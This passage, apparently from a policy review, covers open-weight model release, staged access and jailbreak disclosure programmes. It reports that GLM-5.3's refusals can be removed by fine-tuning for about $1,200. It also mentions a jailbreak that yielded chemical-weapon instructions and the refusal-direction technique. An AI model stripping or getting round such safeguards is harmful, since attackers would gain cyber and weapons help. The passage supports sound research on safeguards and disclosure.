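This is the best-documented case of a release decision that drew on deliberate tampering, but OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the test and judged the result itself. METR (2025) reviewed the method externally but did not evaluate whether OpenAI should release the weights. Wallace and colleagues also sought only a rough upper bound, and attackers can keep trying with better methods for years after the release.

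Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises the approach for relying on a standard that keeps changing and on a company's internal framework, without external oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. OpenAI's second question has a further weakness, because each new open model raises the standard of comparison for the next, so a series of releases could add up to a large increase in risk even if no single release looked significant.

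Thinking Machines ran a similar test on Inkling and its smaller version. It fine-tuned variants to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no new help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what existing open models give. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. The company says that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" in an open-weight model.

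### Thinking Machines and staged release

Thinking Machines wants developers to widen access step by step. A company might first offer a new model to a small group through a monitored API, then to the public, and release the weights only if the evidence from each stage supports it. Meanwhile, defenders would get time to fix their systems, and vetted safety researchers would get white-box access. Customers could also fine-tune the model on the company's servers, where the company could monitor them and revoke their access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiered release, with decisions based on demonstrated safety.

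In August, Zhipu initially gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Staged release could give researchers who study refusal white-box access to stronger models than they can study now, and sooner, but the company would choose who gets access. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Peter Hall that special access is much harder to get for academics who study offensive capabilities than for those who study defence. A company may see jailbreak research as offensive work.

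Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next, or what should stop it. Those criteria would decide whether researchers ever get the weights. The company also has a commercial interest in the plan, though that doesn't make the plan wrong. Its Tinker service offers the kind of hosted fine-tuning that would serve as a middle stage.

### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

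In April 2026, Anthropic staged access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, by giving it only to trusted defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Fasano and colleagues reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had strong capabilities of the same kind.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that on one test, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack from a known flaw in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56. A difference that small could easily be chance. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

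Fasano and colleagues conclude that the model's lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, though they acknowledge that defenders can benefit from the model too. The $1,200 figure suggests that the safeguards matter less than the researchers imply. If Zhipu had trained the model to refuse much more firmly, casual users would have found it harder to misuse, but a determined attacker could still have paid to remove the refusals. The main risk comes from releasing the weights of a model with these abilities.

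If developers responded by withholding such models, researchers would lose access to the newest and largest models to study. They would still have the small models that most refusal studies use and every large model already downloaded. Losing GLM-5.3 would matter little for research on refusal because it refuses so little, but losing a similarly capable open model with strong refusals would matter much more.

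### The US House report on Chinese models

In a joint report on November 20, the chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that American companies are coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models. They estimated that stripping the safeguards from the same model, GLM-5.3, would take "a few thousand dollars in compute". As an early warning, they cited breaches at several large South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

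The report makes 12 recommendations. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), they include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight models. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would similarly promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

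A ban on Chinese models could disrupt refusal research more than either of the other positions, even though it isn't aimed at research. Qwen is one of the most common subjects in refusal studies, and a laboratory with a federal contract might have to replace it, depending on how the rule treated research. American alternatives include Gemma, Olmo and gpt-oss, and new funding could produce better ones, especially if the developers also published their training data. But results on new models would be harder to compare with earlier work on Qwen. Beijing could also reduce the supply, as it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

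Critics of restrictions think they would hurt defenders more than attackers. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that attackers will avoid closed models that companies monitor, and that defenders gain most from wide access because there are far more of them. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the US government to commit tens of billions of dollars to buying safer American open models. Hedlin argues that if America withdrew, the rest of the world would use Chinese ones. This is a strong objection to a ban by one country, but a less convincing reason to release a model more dangerous than any already available, since attackers would have no equivalent if it were withheld.

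Research is a good reason to release models like Llama 3.1 8B, which support most experiments on refusal and add little to what attackers already have, but a weak reason to release a model that would be the first to give everyone a dangerous ability. Vetted access or a small analog model could support much of the same research, and a company that started with either could still release the weights later.

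### Reporting a jailbreak

In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately, gives the company a limited time to fix it, and then publishes. This works reasonably well for API-only models but only partly for open-weight models.

| | API-only model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can fix the weakness? | The provider, for every user at once | The developer in later versions, and hosting companies with filters |
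| What does a delay before publication achieve? | It gives the provider time to protect users | It protects hosted services but not downloaded copies |
| Who needs to know? | The provider, and others whose models share the weakness | The developer, hosting companies, and providers of any commercial models it works on |

Some developers of open models have formal rules for reporting security flaws. Thinking Machines' *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, for instance, explains how to report a flaw and when the company will treat the research as authorised. Such a policy can protect the researcher and improve the next model.

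For API-only models, the main problem is secrecy. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

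OpenAI and Anthropic run private bounty programmes that pay for jailbreaks that make their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and let the company grade their findings against criteria they can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid them to discuss jailbreaks without its consent, even ones it has already fixed. It is unclear whether they may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is necessary, since attackers could use a jailbreak before the company fixes it, but argue that these agreements protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Both have experienced the system as researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers.

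Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar programmes for other kinds of harm, and eventually an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, alert every affected company and limit how long findings stay secret. Researchers at six American universities took a first step towards this in July 2026 with a reporting system that passes submissions to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988.

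The secrecy also limits what other scientists can learn, because findings from a private bounty programme may never be published. Anyone can publish a jailbreak of Llama, so published research may make open models look less secure, compared with closed ones, than they are.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that researchers describe a jailbreak in general terms once the company has fixed it, and keep the full prompts and harmful replies private. This compromise also works for many papers on open models, because readers can assess an attack's success rate without a working prompt. It offers less protection for a finding like the refusal direction, because the scientific explanation gives readers most of what they need to use it.
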